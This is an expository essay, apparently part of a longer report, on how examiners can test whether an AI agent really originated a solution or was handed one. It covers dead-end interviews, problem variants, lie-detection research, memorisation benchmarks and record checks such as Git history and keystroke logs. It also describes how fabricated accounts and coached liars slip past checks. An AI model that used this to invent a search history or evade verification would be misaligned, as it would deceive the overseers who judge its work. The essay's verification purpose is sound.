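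Asking where an attempt went wrong separates an agent that saw the approach fail from one that knows only that it is bad. The examiner could give no points for a vague reason, one for a correct reason that anyone could work out, and two for a specific event she can check. "Best and worst years ignore all the other years" earns one point, while "I added up the differences from the average, got zero for all three players and thought I had made a mistake" earns two. The differences always add up to zero because the positive and negative ones cancel, but someone who had never tried this might not think to mention being puzzled by it.

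When the work involved experiments, the examiner can also ask how the agent knew what had failed. *The Life of a Negative Result* lists four causes of failure whose results look the same: a wrong idea, a bug, random variation in the measurements, and unsuitable settings. An agent that ran the experiment can usually say which of these it checked, even if it never found the cause.

Asking what the agent kept from a failure separates a connected search from a list of unrelated mistakes. For example, a student who finds that the differences from the average cancel out might keep the idea of measuring distance from the average and look for a way to remove the minus signs. A recipient of the solution can reconstruct that link, because the standard deviation squares the differences, which removes the signs. So the answer deserves full marks only if it names something the agent kept that is not visible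 in the solution, such as a test case, a discarded measure that later served as a check, or a piece of code.

The examiner should mix approaches that work with approaches that fail, and word both the same way. Otherwise, an agent could do well by assuming that everything the examiner mentions is a dead end. With three of each, an agent that calls all six dead ends gets half right, and one that guesses at random has a 1 in 64 chance of getting all six right. Answering "I don't know" should not lower the score, since nobody tries everything. A well-prepared recipient can also score highly, so these two questions mainly detect unprepared ones.

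An honest agent can also give wrong answers about which approaches failed and why. In the Prime Intellect experiment, the model Grok 4.5 rejected one modification twice, both times because of a scaling bug it had introduced. If an examiner had asked about the modification, Grok 4.5 might have described a working approach as a failure. The bug would still be strong evidence of a real search, because an agent that had been given the solution would have no reason to invent it, and running the faulty code would reproduce the failure. The examiner should ask to see how the approach failed before marking the answer wrong.

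To test the claimed failures, an evaluator should pick a few at random after the agent has finished listing them, and try them. If the agent lists ten approaches and four of them would not fail as described, an evaluator who tries three has a one in six chance of missing all four.

For the football problem, the examiner can test a student's explanation of a failed approach in about a minute. Suppose the student says that adding up the changes from one year to the next failed because the total depended on the order of the years. The examiner can try this on two players who scored 10, 14, 10, 14 and 10, 10, 14, 14. Both have a standard deviation of 2, but the changes, ignoring signs, add up to 12 for the first player and 4 for the second, so the student is right that the order affects the total.

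Confirming in a trial that an approach fails as the agent described doesn't prove that the agent tried it, since the agent could have predicted the result by thinking about the approach. The trial is more informative if it also confirms an incidental detail the agent reported, such as an unexpected number or an error message.

An examiner who reruns an agent's experiment needs to repeat it before calling the agent's claim false. In 42 of the Prime Intellect runs, the models found that repeating an experiment with the same settings, and even the same random seed, gave slightly different results. A small loss of performance that an agent honestly reported might therefore not appear when the examiner first reruns the experiment.

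The examiner should give each failed attempt a single score, because answers about the same attempt aren't independent. To turn the scores into a likelihood ratio, she would need to try the interview on known originators and on recipients who have had time to prepare.

### Evidence from lie detection

Psychologists have studied similar questions in police-style interviews, where a liar prepares a story and the interviewer asks about something the liar didn't expect. In *Outsmarting the Liars*, Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2009) interviewed pairs of people separately about a lunch they claimed to have had together. After some predictable questions, the interviewer asked where things were and when they happened, and had each person draw the restaurant's layout. The researchers expected pairs of liars to agree with each other less than pairs of truth tellers, but only on the unexpected questions.

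Asking about the process seems more useful than asking about the outcome. CREST's *Interview Tactics*, a guide from a British research centre on security threats, reports that in one experiment liars gave more detail than truth tellers about outcomes but less about process. An agent that was given its solution is in a similar position, because it has the outcome but has to make up the process.

*A cognitive approach to lie detection* pools experiments on three interviewing techniques: asking unexpected questions, making the interview mentally demanding and encouraging people to say more. When interviewers used these techniques, judges correctly identified 67% of truth tellers and 67% of liars, compared with 57% and 47% in standard interviews. The improvement is useful, but judges still mistook a third of the truth tellers for liars.

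Unexpected questions don't always help the person asking them. In one pair of experiments, interviewers who used them still did no better than chance, although observers who read transcripts judged the answers more accurately. An examiner should therefore record the interview and have someone else score it.

Interviewers can also count *complications*, Vrij's term for events that make a story less simple, such as missing a friend who was waiting at a different entrance. Failed attempts are complications in the story of a discovery. Vrij, Palena and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship between Complications, Common Knowledge Details and Self-handicapping Strategies and Veracity*, combined 14 studies and found that truth tellers reported more complications than liars, by 0.51 to 0.62 standard deviations. If the counts are roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen truth teller mentions more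 than a randomly chosen liar about 65% of the time, which is better than chance but too weak to decide a case on.

Liars gave more stereotyped details that anyone could supply, and more excuses for not giving details. In an account of a search, a stereotyped detail would be "I tried the standard methods first", and an excuse would be "there isn't much to say, it came to me quickly". Such excuses should be interpreted carefully, because some solutions do come quickly.

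Coaching does not necessarily help liars. In *The Efficacy of Using Countermeasures in a Model Statement Interview*, Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2020) asked 201 students in Lebanon, Mexico and South Korea to describe a city trip. Some had made the trip, and the others spent up to twenty minutes researching the city and inventing one. Some of the liars also read an explanation of complications, stereotyped details and excuses, with examples. These coached liars still reported fewer complications than truth tellers. But coached liars had managed to sound like truth tellers on an older checklist of signs of truthfulness.

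These liars were students inventing a holiday at short notice. A recipient with a week to prepare, or a language model that can draft a hundred versions of a story, might lie considerably better. But an examiner can check some of the reported failures by reproducing them, which the lie detection researchers mostly could not do.

### Examinations and trade secrets

Oral examinations are the most familiar way to check whether someone did the work they submitted, but a candidate can prepare by studying the finished work. A question about an earlier version would be harder to prepare for this way. For example, an examiner could ask a student what their program printed before it worked, because the final code seldom contains the answer.

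The official comment on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that nearly every American state has adopted in some form, says that protected information can include the results of long and expensive research showing that a process will *not* work. Those results are valuable because a competitor who obtains them can skip the same dead ends. This matters to an examiner because someone who steals a solution can also steal the knowledge of what failed.

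The same law allows a company to use a secret that it discovered independently, so disputes often depend on how the company developed its product. If it had access to a rival's secret and quickly produced something very similar, with no record of earlier designs or failed tests, a court may infer that it copied. The missing record is persuasive because a company doing expensive research would normally have kept one, but it is much weaker evidence against someone who solved a puzzle on scrap paper.

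### Examiners who give away the answers

An examiner can accidentally teach a recipient what to say. In *The Substance of False Confessions* (2010), the law professor Brandon Garrett examined the confessions of people whom DNA tests later cleared. All but two contained detailed and accurate information about the crime, which innocent people could not have known from experience. Garrett concludes that police probably disclosed many of these details during questioning, which he calls contamination. A leading question, a photograph or a visit to the crime scene can reveal such details.

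Those details made the confessions convincing, and the same thing could happen in an interview about a search. Suppose the examiner asks, "Did you have trouble with the minus signs?" A recipient can agree and, a few minutes later, describe the trouble in his own words. If nobody recorded the question, his description looks like independent knowledge.

It is safest for someone who hasn't seen the list of dead ends to ask the first three questions, because she can't leak what's on it. Whoever asks them should avoid saying "good" or "exactly", because the agent can learn from either word which of its guesses was right. The scorer should then check the transcript and give no credit for any detail that appeared in a question before it appeared in an answer.

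An AI agent keeps everything the examiner has said in its context, so an early hint can improve every later answer. Restarting the agent from a copy saved before the interview removes the hint. The agent may also be able to search the internet or ask another model during the interview, in which case the examiner is testing the agent together with those sources. Questions that work well once may be circulating among candidates the following week, so the examiner needs new dead ends for each round.

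### Honest originators with nothing to report

Some originators will fail the interview because they have forgotten their failed attempts or succeeded on the first try. The examiner can ask an originator who succeeded immediately what they would have tried next, but many people don't plan a second attempt until the first one fails.

For AI agents, the most serious problem is losing the record of their earlier work. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. When a long search exceeds that limit, the software running the agent typically deletes or summarises the oldest material. A new session usually starts without any of the record unless the software supplies saved notes. A model that spent three days on a problem can then be no better able to describe its failed attempts than one that was given the solution.

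An agent's knowledge of its failed approaches depends largely on what it wrote down. *The Life of a Negative Result* describes an AI project on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, in which all 650 conjectures from the first round failed. The system kept a file on 106 candidates, listing the conditions under which each had failed and what would justify retrying it. It read this file before starting the second round. In one of the Prime Intellect runs, the model Opus 5 retried a setting it had earlier found useless. Other parts of the method had changed since then, and the setting now produced the run's best result so far.

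An agent with a file of notes on its search could answer questions about its dead ends well, but so could any other agent that read the file. The interview would then test access to the notes, and the examiner would have to establish separately when the agent wrote them. It is better to hold the interview at the end of the search, before the software discards anything. If that is impossible, the examiner should find out what the agent still had access to before interpreting its answers.

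Originators can also be wrong about why something failed. In another experiment covered by *The Life of a Negative Result*, researchers from Princeton and elsewhere gave an AI agent the main questions from two unpublished papers and up to 120 hours to write each paper itself. For one paper, the agent looked for a useful signal inside a model, failed a few times and concluded that no such signal existed. That conclusion was far too broad for a few attempts, but the agent did make those attempts. An examiner who marks only the explanation would penalise the agent for poor reasoning, even though she wants to know whether it did the search. She should mark the agent's account of what happened separately from its explanation, and only the account should count as evidence of origin.

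How strongly a missing answer suggests that an agent received its solution depends on how often each type of agent fails to answer. Suppose that 30% of originators and 90% of unprepared recipients can't describe any failed approach. Recipients are then three times as likely to have nothing to report, so even odds become a 25% chance that the agent is an originator. If the software has wiped the agent's context, almost every originator will have nothing to report either, and the examiner should not change her estimate.

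## Posing nearby variants of the problem

An agent that has lost its notes can't describe its failed attempts, but it can still try a slightly different problem. If it only remembers an answer, a small change to the problem should reveal this. Variants are much less useful for distinguishing an agent that found a solution from one that studied it, because both may be able to adapt the solution.

### Four kinds of variant

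The smallest *n* for which *n*² + *n* + 41 is not prime is 40. An examiner can change that problem in four ways.

| Kind of variant | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| New wording or numbers, same method | Put 17 in place of 41 | 16 |
| A condition removed, so the method breaks | Put 19 in place of 41 | 1 |
| A stronger goal | Find the smallest *n* that gives neither a prime nor a multiple of 41 | 44 |
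| No solution | Find the smallest *n* that gives a multiple of a prime below 41 | None |

Changing a problem's wording or numbers tests whether the agent has a method or just remembers the answer. Removing a condition tests whether it knows what the method depends on. The problem may not state that condition. For example, the shortcut "subtract one from the constant" works only if every earlier value is prime. Changing the constant to 19 breaks this condition, though the problem's wording doesn't show it.

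A stronger goal tests how far the agent can go beyond the solution. For n² + n + 41, one such goal is to find a composite value that isn't a multiple of 41. Both n = 40 and n = 41 give multiples of 41. The next two values of n give primes, and n = 44 gives 2021 = 43 × 47. Neither knowing why 40 works nor having counted up to 40 helps an agent find 44, so an originator who stopped at 40 has to do new work, like everyone else.

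The version with no solution tests whether the agent notices that no solution exists. The values' remainders on division by a prime *p* repeat every *p* steps, so a prime below 41 that divided any value would also divide one of the first 37. Those are all primes of 41 or more. A brute-force searcher has already computed everything this argument needs, but a recipient can deduce the same list of primes from the original answer.

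Removing a condition can leave a problem with several answers or none, and the examiner should know which. *Cognitive Schemas, Laws and Tasks* (2026) calls the first kind of problem underdetermined and the second inconsistent. Without the word "smallest", the original problem is underdetermined, since 40, 41 and 44 all qualify. If the problem keeps "smallest" but allows negative numbers, it has no solution, because −41, −82, −123 and so on all give multiples of 41 that aren't prime.

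When a problem's conditions contradict each other, each consistent subset of them usually still defines a solvable problem with its own answer (*FlowEdit*, 2026). An agent that identifies the contradiction and then solves one of those problems has understood the question, and the examiner should give it credit.

### Seventeen and nineteen

If 17 replaces 41 in *n*² + *n* + 41, the values for *n* = 0 to 15 run from 17 to 257 and are all prime. At *n* = 16 the value is 289 = 17². Someone who knows the reason for the original answer, that *n*² + *n* + *c* equals *c*² when *n* = *c* − 1, can say "16" at once. A brute-force searcher who never noticed this has to test 17 more numbers. An examiner who rewards speed will therefore rank a recipient who was told the reason above an originator who found the answer by brute force.

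He was a little lucky, because his reason shows that 16 gives a number that isn't prime but doesn't show that every smaller number gives a prime. The pattern holds for only six primes: 2, 3, 5, 11, 17 and 41.

With 19, the pattern predicts 18, but the smallest answer is 1, because 1 + 1 + 19 = 21, which is not prime. An examiner who checks only that 18 gives a composite number, 361 = 19², will miss the mistake. The brute-force searcher finds 1 on her second try, but so does anyone cautious enough to check small cases, so a correct answer is almost no evidence of origin. An answer of 18 is more informative, because it shows that the agent trusted a formula without checking it. However, an originator who spotted the pattern during her own search could make the same mistake.

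### Changing the names and numbers

Most of the evidence on variants comes from experiments on whether language models had memorised their test problems. These experiments are relevant because a model that has memorised a solution is a recipient, but few of them include a known originator for comparison.

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 primary-school word problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions than on the originals, though the drop was negligible for GPT-4o, one of the stronger models. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names, and adding one irrelevant clause to a problem lowered it by up to 65%.

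By 2026 that drop had mostly disappeared, even in a small model. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (Kutakh, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on a thousand GSM-Symbolic problems and found that accuracy fell by 1.3 percentage points. Only 1.8% of the problems went from right to wrong.

Changing only the presentation has a similarly small effect on strong models, with one exception. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) altered problems from the AIME, an American school competition, in 13 ways, such as reversing the order of the words, and told the models how to undo each change. Average accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while some freely downloadable models lost about half. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused to process the scrambled text, so most of that drop doesn't show whether it had memorised the solutions.

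Accuracy fell more on harder problems, at least in older models. *Putnam-AXIOM* (Gulati, Miranda and colleagues, 2025) varied 100 problems from the Putnam, a difficult competition for North American undergraduates. OpenAI's o1-preview did best on the originals, but its accuracy fell on the variants by 19.6 points according to the abstract, or by 17% according to the results section.

Gulati and colleagues also deliberately created a recipient by training a model on the original problems. Its accuracy rose from 23% to 80% on the originals, but only from 12% to 33% on the variants. In 63 of the 100 variants, only the wording and the variable names had changed, so the answer was the same. If the model had recognised those problems, remembered answers alone should have brought its accuracy on the variants to roughly 50%. Much of what it learned apparently depended on the original wording.

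Variants help identify recipients who have memorised a solution without learning to use it. If an originator would solve 80% of such variants and a recipient of this kind would solve 33%, each correct answer favours origination by 0.80/0.33, or about 2.4 to 1. That ratio applies only to recipients of this kind.

### Changing the problem so that the method fails

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested models on two variants of each of 279 competition problems, written by annotators with mathematical training. Both variants looked much like the original, but the original method still solved only the "simple" one and not the "hard" one. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 94% on the originals, 95% on the simple variants and 78% on the hard ones. All 18 models tested did worse on the hard variants.

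In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three of them are picked at random. The chance that the three sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the hard variant, the three give presentations in a particular order, and the task is to find the chance that the first sits next to the second and the second next to the third. The second presenter must now sit between the other two, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this wrong in half of 20 trials. In 30% of its mistakes, it treated the new condition as the old one and followed the original reasoning.

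Huang and colleagues designed the hard variants to be harder than the original problems, so a lower score on them doesn't by itself indicate memorisation. They inspected 20 errors from each of two models and attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorised techniques or assumptions. The models they tested are now old, and the best current ones would presumably do much better.

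In a more direct test of recipients, the models received each original problem with its solution before trying the variant. This helped nearly all of them on the simple variants. On the hard ones, it fixed many errors but caused many new ones, so most models improved by less than 5 points. A recipient with the solution in front of him may therefore do well on simple variants, so an examiner who wants to catch him needs some variants on which the solution is misleading.

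Variants can be difficult even when the overall method still works. Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, rewrote 1,051 Putnam problems so that the setting and answer changed but the plan of the proof did not. Scores fell by a median of 10.3 points across 18 models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from 2026, fell from 57% to 33% on the 76 pairs with valid results, so the effect persists in at least one newer model.

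Much of this drop probably reflects difficulty rather than recall. An AI judge given both versions and their solutions rated 487 of the rewrites harder than the originals. On the 537 it rated equally difficult, accuracy fell by only 3.4 points on average.

Luck also makes individual results misleading. When Hao and colleagues changed only the names of the variables, the median model failed 40% of the problems it had previously solved. Yet no model's overall accuracy fell by as much as six points, because new successes on other problems offset most of the loss. An agent can solve a problem once and fail it the next time without having memorised anything. The examiner should therefore pose the original again alongside the variant, several times if possible.

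Swapping the question and the answer is another way to change the goal. If the original problem gives a speed and a time and asks for the distance, the reversed version gives the distance and asks for the time. *ReverseMath* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) automated this and found no consistent effect on scores across 20 downloadable models. DeepSeek-R1-32B fell from 57% to 38% on one set of AIME problems, while Gemma3-27B rose from 16% to 44% on another. But models sometimes answered a reversed problem with the original answer, which the new problem had already given them. That mistake is much better evidence of recall than a lower score is.

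Computer science offers unusually clean pairs of variants, because changing one detail can turn an easy problem into one for which nobody knows a fast general method. For example, it is easy to check whether a graph can be coloured with two colours so that no joined points match, but hard to check this for three colours. In *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?*, Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) built 12 families of such pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all of the two-colour problems and 52% of the three-colour ones. Across all 12 families, it solved 94% of the easy problems and 68% of the hard ones.

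They also had an AI system rewrite the problems repeatedly to remove textbook wording and make a panel of models fail. This lowered average accuracy by 29.6 points on the easy problems and 19.5 on the hard ones. Ordinary rewording would probably lower accuracy less, because the system was looking for wording that caused failures. Many of the failures on the hard problems also came from malformed or truncated code, which isn't evidence that a model had memorised the solution.

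### Asking for something impossible

In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) paired 30 solvable mechanics problems with impossible versions that differed in one value or assumption. In one impossible version, a gauge shows that the end of a beam moved down, although the other data imply that it lifted off its support. The models had to mark each problem "solved" or "cannot solve" and were not warned that some were impossible.

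Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol rejected all 30 impossible problems, while Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected two. Skill at solving valid problems didn't fully explain the differences. GPT-5.5 solved 16 of 25 separate valid problems and rejected 28 of the impossible ones. Opus 4.8 solved 19 of the valid problems but rejected only seven of the impossible ones.

A model can notice the flaw in an impossible problem and still mark the problem "solved". Three other recent models failed to reject a total of 12 impossible problems, but all 12 replies mentioned the flaw. In 11 of them, the model repaired the problem, answered the repaired version and marked the original "solved". An examiner should read the explanation as well as the status before concluding that an agent missed the contradiction.

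Each impossible problem also needs a solvable version, because an agent that rejects impossible problems may reject valid ones too. The model gpt-oss-120b rejected ten impossible problems, but it also rejected 14 valid ones, each time on the grounds that the calculation was too hard to do by hand. Warning agents about flaws is also risky. When Yang and Wang replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the defect, three of four models rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three also solved fewer valid ones.

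### Choosing and calibrating variants

The best variants are ones that an originator probably met before finding the solution. An examiner can look for them in the records of several agents known to have solved the problem themselves. Simpler cases are good candidates, since people often solve one before attempting the full problem. So are partial results, such as the 1.5/*L* limit that GPT-5 Pro proved when the best possible was 1.75/*L*.

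A third possibility is a version of the problem on which one of the failed approaches would have worked. In the football problem, comparing each player's best and worst years doesn't measure consistency properly over twenty seasons, but it does over two, because the gap is then always twice the standard deviation. It already fails with three, since totals of 10, 10, 14 and 10, 12, 14 have the same gap but standard deviations of about 1.89 and 1.63.

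A recipient could work this out if the examiner described the approach and asked about two seasons. The examiner would do better to ask first whether any of the agent's failed approaches worked on a simpler version of the problem. A recipient would then have to think of both the approach and the simpler version, and the finished solution may suggest neither.

Extensions of the solution are less useful for identifying who found it. Wouter van Doorn, who simplifies and generalises proofs that language models give him, may well know more about how a result extends than the model that found it.

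Judging difficulty by eye is unreliable, so the examiner should try the variants on agents whose history she knows. With language models she can use three groups of runs of the same model, which keeps general ability equal:

1. The first group finds the original solution without help.
2. The second receives the finished solution and time to study it.
3. The third tries the variant without having seen the original problem or its solution.

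If the third group nearly always succeeds, the variant tests only general skill, and the examiner should drop it. If the first two groups do equally well, the variant can't distinguish originators from prepared recipients, however difficult it is.

Suppose 16 of 20 originators and 6 of 20 recipients solve a variant. A correct answer then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, and a wrong answer has a ratio of 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. With groups this small, these estimates are rough, and a 95% confidence interval for the first ratio runs from about 1.3 to 5.4. The examiner should also test the chosen variants on new groups, because the variants with the best results among many candidates will have got them partly by chance.

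### Regenerating an idea after losing it

The ability to adapt an idea seems like a sign that someone really understands it. In *Truly Part Of You*, Yudkowsky (2007) suggests asking whether you could regenerate something you know if it were deleted from your mind. The test is stricter when more is deleted. Yudkowsky thinks he could prove Pythagoras's theorem again if he lost every proof of it, but he is less confident that he would notice there was a theorem to prove if he also lost the theorem itself.

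The essay connects the ability to regenerate an idea with the ability to solve variants of it. A shepherd counts sheep by dropping a pebble into a bucket each time a sheep leaves the fold and removing one each time a sheep returns. An apprentice who copies this without understanding it won't know what to do after accidentally dropping in an extra pebble. Similarly, someone who knows only that two plus four is six can't work out two plus five. Someone who can generate the idea themselves can change one of its parameters and work out the new result.

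This is a good criterion for understanding, but it doesn't show whether an agent found the solution itself. The brute-force searcher can regenerate 40 by counting again, but the recipient who knows that *n* = *c* − 1 gives *c*² can regenerate it faster and can also adapt it to 17. Conversely, a model that finds a proof in one lucky run out of a hundred did originate the proof, but it would probably fail to find it again.

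In *Truly Part of You*, Yudkowsky advises readers whose thoughts came from outside to make sure that the thoughts come "from inside as well". He doesn't present the test as a way to tell where a thought came from. A reader who follows his advice will pass the test despite having received the thought from someone else, much like the children in Klahr and Nigam's experiment who mastered a method by being taught it.

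Even a successful regeneration can depend partly on memory. One reader of the essay described helping a daughter with a polynomial equation and deriving the quadratic formula from scratch, realising only at the end where the work was leading. The reader could not tell how much faint memories had guided the derivation.

If the agent is software, an examiner can perform the deletion by restoring a copy saved before the agent had the solution. If the copy solves the problem in nine runs out of ten, the agent could easily have found the solution itself. If the copy fails all 30 independent runs, its chance of success per run is probably below 10%, and a claim to have found the solution in a single run deserves suspicion. Neither result establishes what happened the first time, since a capable agent may still have looked up the answer.

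Correct answers to variants should therefore count as weaker evidence than wrong ones. Suppose originators solve a variant 80% of the time, recipients who have only memorised the solution 33%, and recipients who have studied it 80%. If half of all recipients have studied it, a recipient solves the variant 56.5% of the time on average. If the odds are even beforehand, a correct answer raises the probability that the agent originated the solution only to 59%, while a wrong one lowers it to 31%. Adding more variants won't help much if recipients can solve them all using the same explanation.

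## Checking the account of how the solution was found

An examiner who has asked about failures and variants can also ask what the agent tried first, what it tried next, and why. A finished proof doesn't show this, because it presents the argument in order rather than the order in which anyone thought of it. The order of discovery is easy to invent, and honest people often get it wrong, so an account of it is much more useful when the examiner can compare it with something written at the time.

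### Steps out of order

In a real search, the agent has some reason for each step when it takes it. Someone who invents a search works backwards from the solution and can forget what he wasn't supposed to know yet. Suppose a solver says she looked for the smallest *n* for which *n*² + *n* + 41 is not prime by trying 40 first. That is an odd place to start unless she already suspected the answer. If she suspected it because she noticed that 40 gives a multiple of 41, she should be able to say so.

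A tool can also appear in an account before the difficulty it solves. In the football problem, a student contradicts himself if he says he squared the differences from the average to stop them cancelling and only later discovered that they cancel. If he just says he squared them first, he may have seen squares in another formula, so the examiner should ask where the idea came from.

Signs of a detour in a solution are some evidence that the agent searched for it. A searcher who takes a roundabout route often leaves part of that route in the solution, such as a condition that the proof never uses or a variable that the program never reads. An agent that was given a tidy solution has little reason to add such things, but one that was given an untidy solution will inherit them.

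### Honest accounts in the wrong order

In 1963 the biologist Peter Medawar gave a radio talk called *Is the Scientific Paper a Fraud?* He complained that the standard format misrepresents how scientists think, not that they report false results. In that format, researchers present their results as if they had collected them without any expectations, and interpret them only in the discussion at the end. Medawar argued that researchers start with a guess, which determines what they choose to observe, so he suggested putting the discussion first.

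The philosopher Imre Lakatos made a similar complaint about mathematics in *Proofs and Refutations*. In one of his examples, Augustin-Louis Cauchy published a proof in 1821 that if infinitely many functions without jumps have a convergent sum, that sum has no jumps either. Joseph Fourier's work on heat had already supplied sums that do jump. In 1847 Philipp Seidel found a hidden assumption in the proof, roughly that the sum converges at a comparable rate everywhere. Mathematicians now call this uniform convergence. A modern textbook defines it first and then proves the theorem, so the reader learns the condition before seeing the problem that led to its discovery.

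Originators and recipients both write papers out of chronological order, so the order of a finished paper barely helps to tell them apart (its likelihood ratio is close to 1). The examiner needs to ask for a separate account in the order things happened, and to make clear that it can be untidy.

An agent that did search for its solution can still give a false account of the search. In 1913 the physicist Robert Millikan published a measurement of the electron's charge based on 58 oil drops, which he described as all the drops he had studied over 60 consecutive days. The historian Gerald Holton later read Millikan's notebooks and found many more drops, so the statement was wrong, but nobody doubts that Millikan did the experiment. The important question is whether the false part of an account concerns access to someone else's solution.

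### Leibniz and Newton's *Principia*

In February 1689 Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz published an essay on the causes of planetary motion, the *Tentamen de motuum coelestium causis*. Isaac Newton's *Principia*, which covers the same subject, had come out in 1687. Leibniz admitted to knowing a 1688 journal review of the *Principia*, but said that he first saw the book itself in Rome, after he had written the essay.

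In the essay, a fluid carries each planet around the sun at a speed inversely proportional to its distance from the sun. This gives Kepler's rule that the line from the sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Leibniz then used his differential calculus to show that a planet on an elliptical orbit must be pulled towards the sun by a force that weakens with the square of the distance. Citing the review, he acknowledged that Newton had the same law, and added that he couldn't tell from the review how Newton had reached it.

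Nobody could have refuted Leibniz's story from his essay alone. Kepler's ellipses lead to the inverse-square law no matter who does the calculation, so Leibniz could have agreed with Newton without having read him. The differences between their work also made the story plausible, since Newton rejected the fluid that Leibniz used and presented his own arguments geometrically.

About three centuries later, the historian Domenico Bertoloni Meli studied Leibniz's unpublished manuscripts and found reading notes on the *Principia*. In *Equivalence and Priority* (1993), he dates them to the autumn of 1688, before the essay appeared. Other manuscripts show Leibniz working towards the theory he published. So Leibniz had studied Newton's book, and not only the review, while developing his own account.

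The notes show that he knew how Newton had derived the law before he published his own derivation, which he had denied. Any credit he deserves for the essay has to take that knowledge into account. The notes don't show that he copied the essay, because the fluid and the calculus in it were still his. Finding this evidence also took luck, since most people don't keep their reading notes and few have historians who look for them.

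### Records, leftovers and what was possible

An examiner can check an account in this order:

1. Compare it with dated notebooks, logs and version histories.
2. Look in the solution for false starts that it no longer needs.
3. Test whether each reported step was possible with what the agent knew at the time.

The examiner should check the records first, because they can contradict a story that is otherwise perfectly consistent, as Leibniz's was. She should look for ideas that appear earlier than the account places them, and for a complete solution with no recorded work before it. Such a solution isn't proof of copying, because some people work on paper and type up only the result. She should also ask who controlled the dates. Git, the most widely used system for storing versions of a program, lets an author choose the date on each version and rewrite earlier ones. A history that has never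 left the agent's own computer is therefore weak evidence, unless the agent made a cryptographic commitment to its contents at the time.

The examiner can look for leftovers by asking what each part of the solution is for. An originator may be able to explain that an odd condition belonged to an approach she later dropped, and an early draft may confirm it. If she has forgotten, the leftover is still mild evidence of a search. The absence of leftovers is not evidence either way, because polishing removes them.

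The last check requires a list of what each step depended on and when the agent could have known it. This will detect an account in which the agent uses a theorem before anyone had proved it. Leibniz's account would have passed, because he could have done everything in his essay with Kepler's laws and his own calculus.

The examiner can also use this check to estimate how much luck the account requires. If the agent reports choosing correctly ten times in a row between two equally promising options, the chance of doing so by guessing is 1 in 1,024. The agent probably had reasons it hasn't mentioned or already knew the solution.

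### Composing and copying at the keyboard

A keystroke log, the most detailed record of writing, stores every key a person presses and when. People composing a text stop to think and go back to change things, while people copying one mostly type straight through.

Crossley and colleagues (2024), in *Plagiarism Detection Using Keystroke Logs*, trained a program to distinguish composed essays from transcribed ones with about 99% accuracy. People who were composing paused more before words and sentences, and inserted and revised more. Kundu and colleagues (2024), in *Keystroke Dynamics Against Academic Dishonesty in the Age of LLMs*, built a less accurate detector to distinguish unaided writing from writing assisted by a language model. Its accuracy was 75% to 86% when its training data matched the test conditions, and ranged from 52%, which is close to chance, to 81% when they didn't match.

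Even 99% accuracy can be too low when copying is rare, as with software that flags AI-written essays. If one essay in a hundred is copied, half the essays that a 99% accurate detector flags will be genuine. A student who types up her own handwritten draft will also look like a copyist. Someone who knows about the log can pause and make mistakes on purpose, which people who are just asked to transcribe an essay have no reason to do.

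More fundamentally, a keystroke log only shows who composed the words, and that person may not have had the idea. A log of van Doorn rewriting ChatGPT's proofs would presumably be full of real pauses and revisions.

### The unit distance proof

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that a suitably scaled square grid is close to the best arrangement, which would mean that the maximum number of pairs grows only slightly faster than *n*. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. The model's arrangements give at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many *n*, for some fixed δ above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin soon showed that δ can be 0.014.

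OpenAI published a proof and an abridged version of the model's reasoning trace, along with a companion paper by nine outside mathematicians. That paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), explains that the model generated the mathematics in one attempt and that people then improved the exposition with the help of Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that no outside expert had seen the original output, and Smithsonian magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* describes the published trace as a "rewritten summary". An examiner therefore has two documents about the search, neither of which is the model's original output.

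The mathematicians still learned a good deal from them. Arul Shankar noticed that most of the thoughts in the trace were attempts to build a counterexample, although nearly everyone believed the conjecture. The model went quickly through ideas from many areas of mathematics. When it reached the crucial one, in a paragraph beginning "Suppose optimistically that", it worked methodically towards the proof. Earlier in the trace, the model noted that the best arrangements might need very complicated algebraic numbers, and concluded, "Number fields deserve a closer look."

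A number field is a system of numbers that extends the fractions, and its degree measures how large the extension is. Erdős's grid uses numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. These belong to a number field of degree 2. The model generalised the grid by using fields of higher and higher degree while limiting the size of the numbers. The obvious way would have been to choose another field and use larger and larger numbers from it.

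Sawin explains why people were unlikely to make that change. The obvious generalisation gives exactly Erdős's original bound whichever field one chooses, so raising the degree brings no small improvement that would encourage anyone to keep raising it. A claim that the bound improved with the degree, and that this suggested going further, would therefore be false, though someone inventing an account of the discovery might easily make it.

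The proof also contains leftover features that it doesn't need. It requires an infinite tower of number fields, each inside the next, and the model used extensions of degree 3 to build it. Alon and colleagues use degree 2, which simplifies the notation, and write that the model's reason for using 3 is unclear. In one line of the trace, the model mentions possible "nuisances" with degree 2 that disappear with degree 3. The model also balanced the number of primes in its construction against the size of the fields, an approach the mathematicians call "unnecessarily subtle" in retrospect. After reading the proof, Sawin saw that a single prime is enough.

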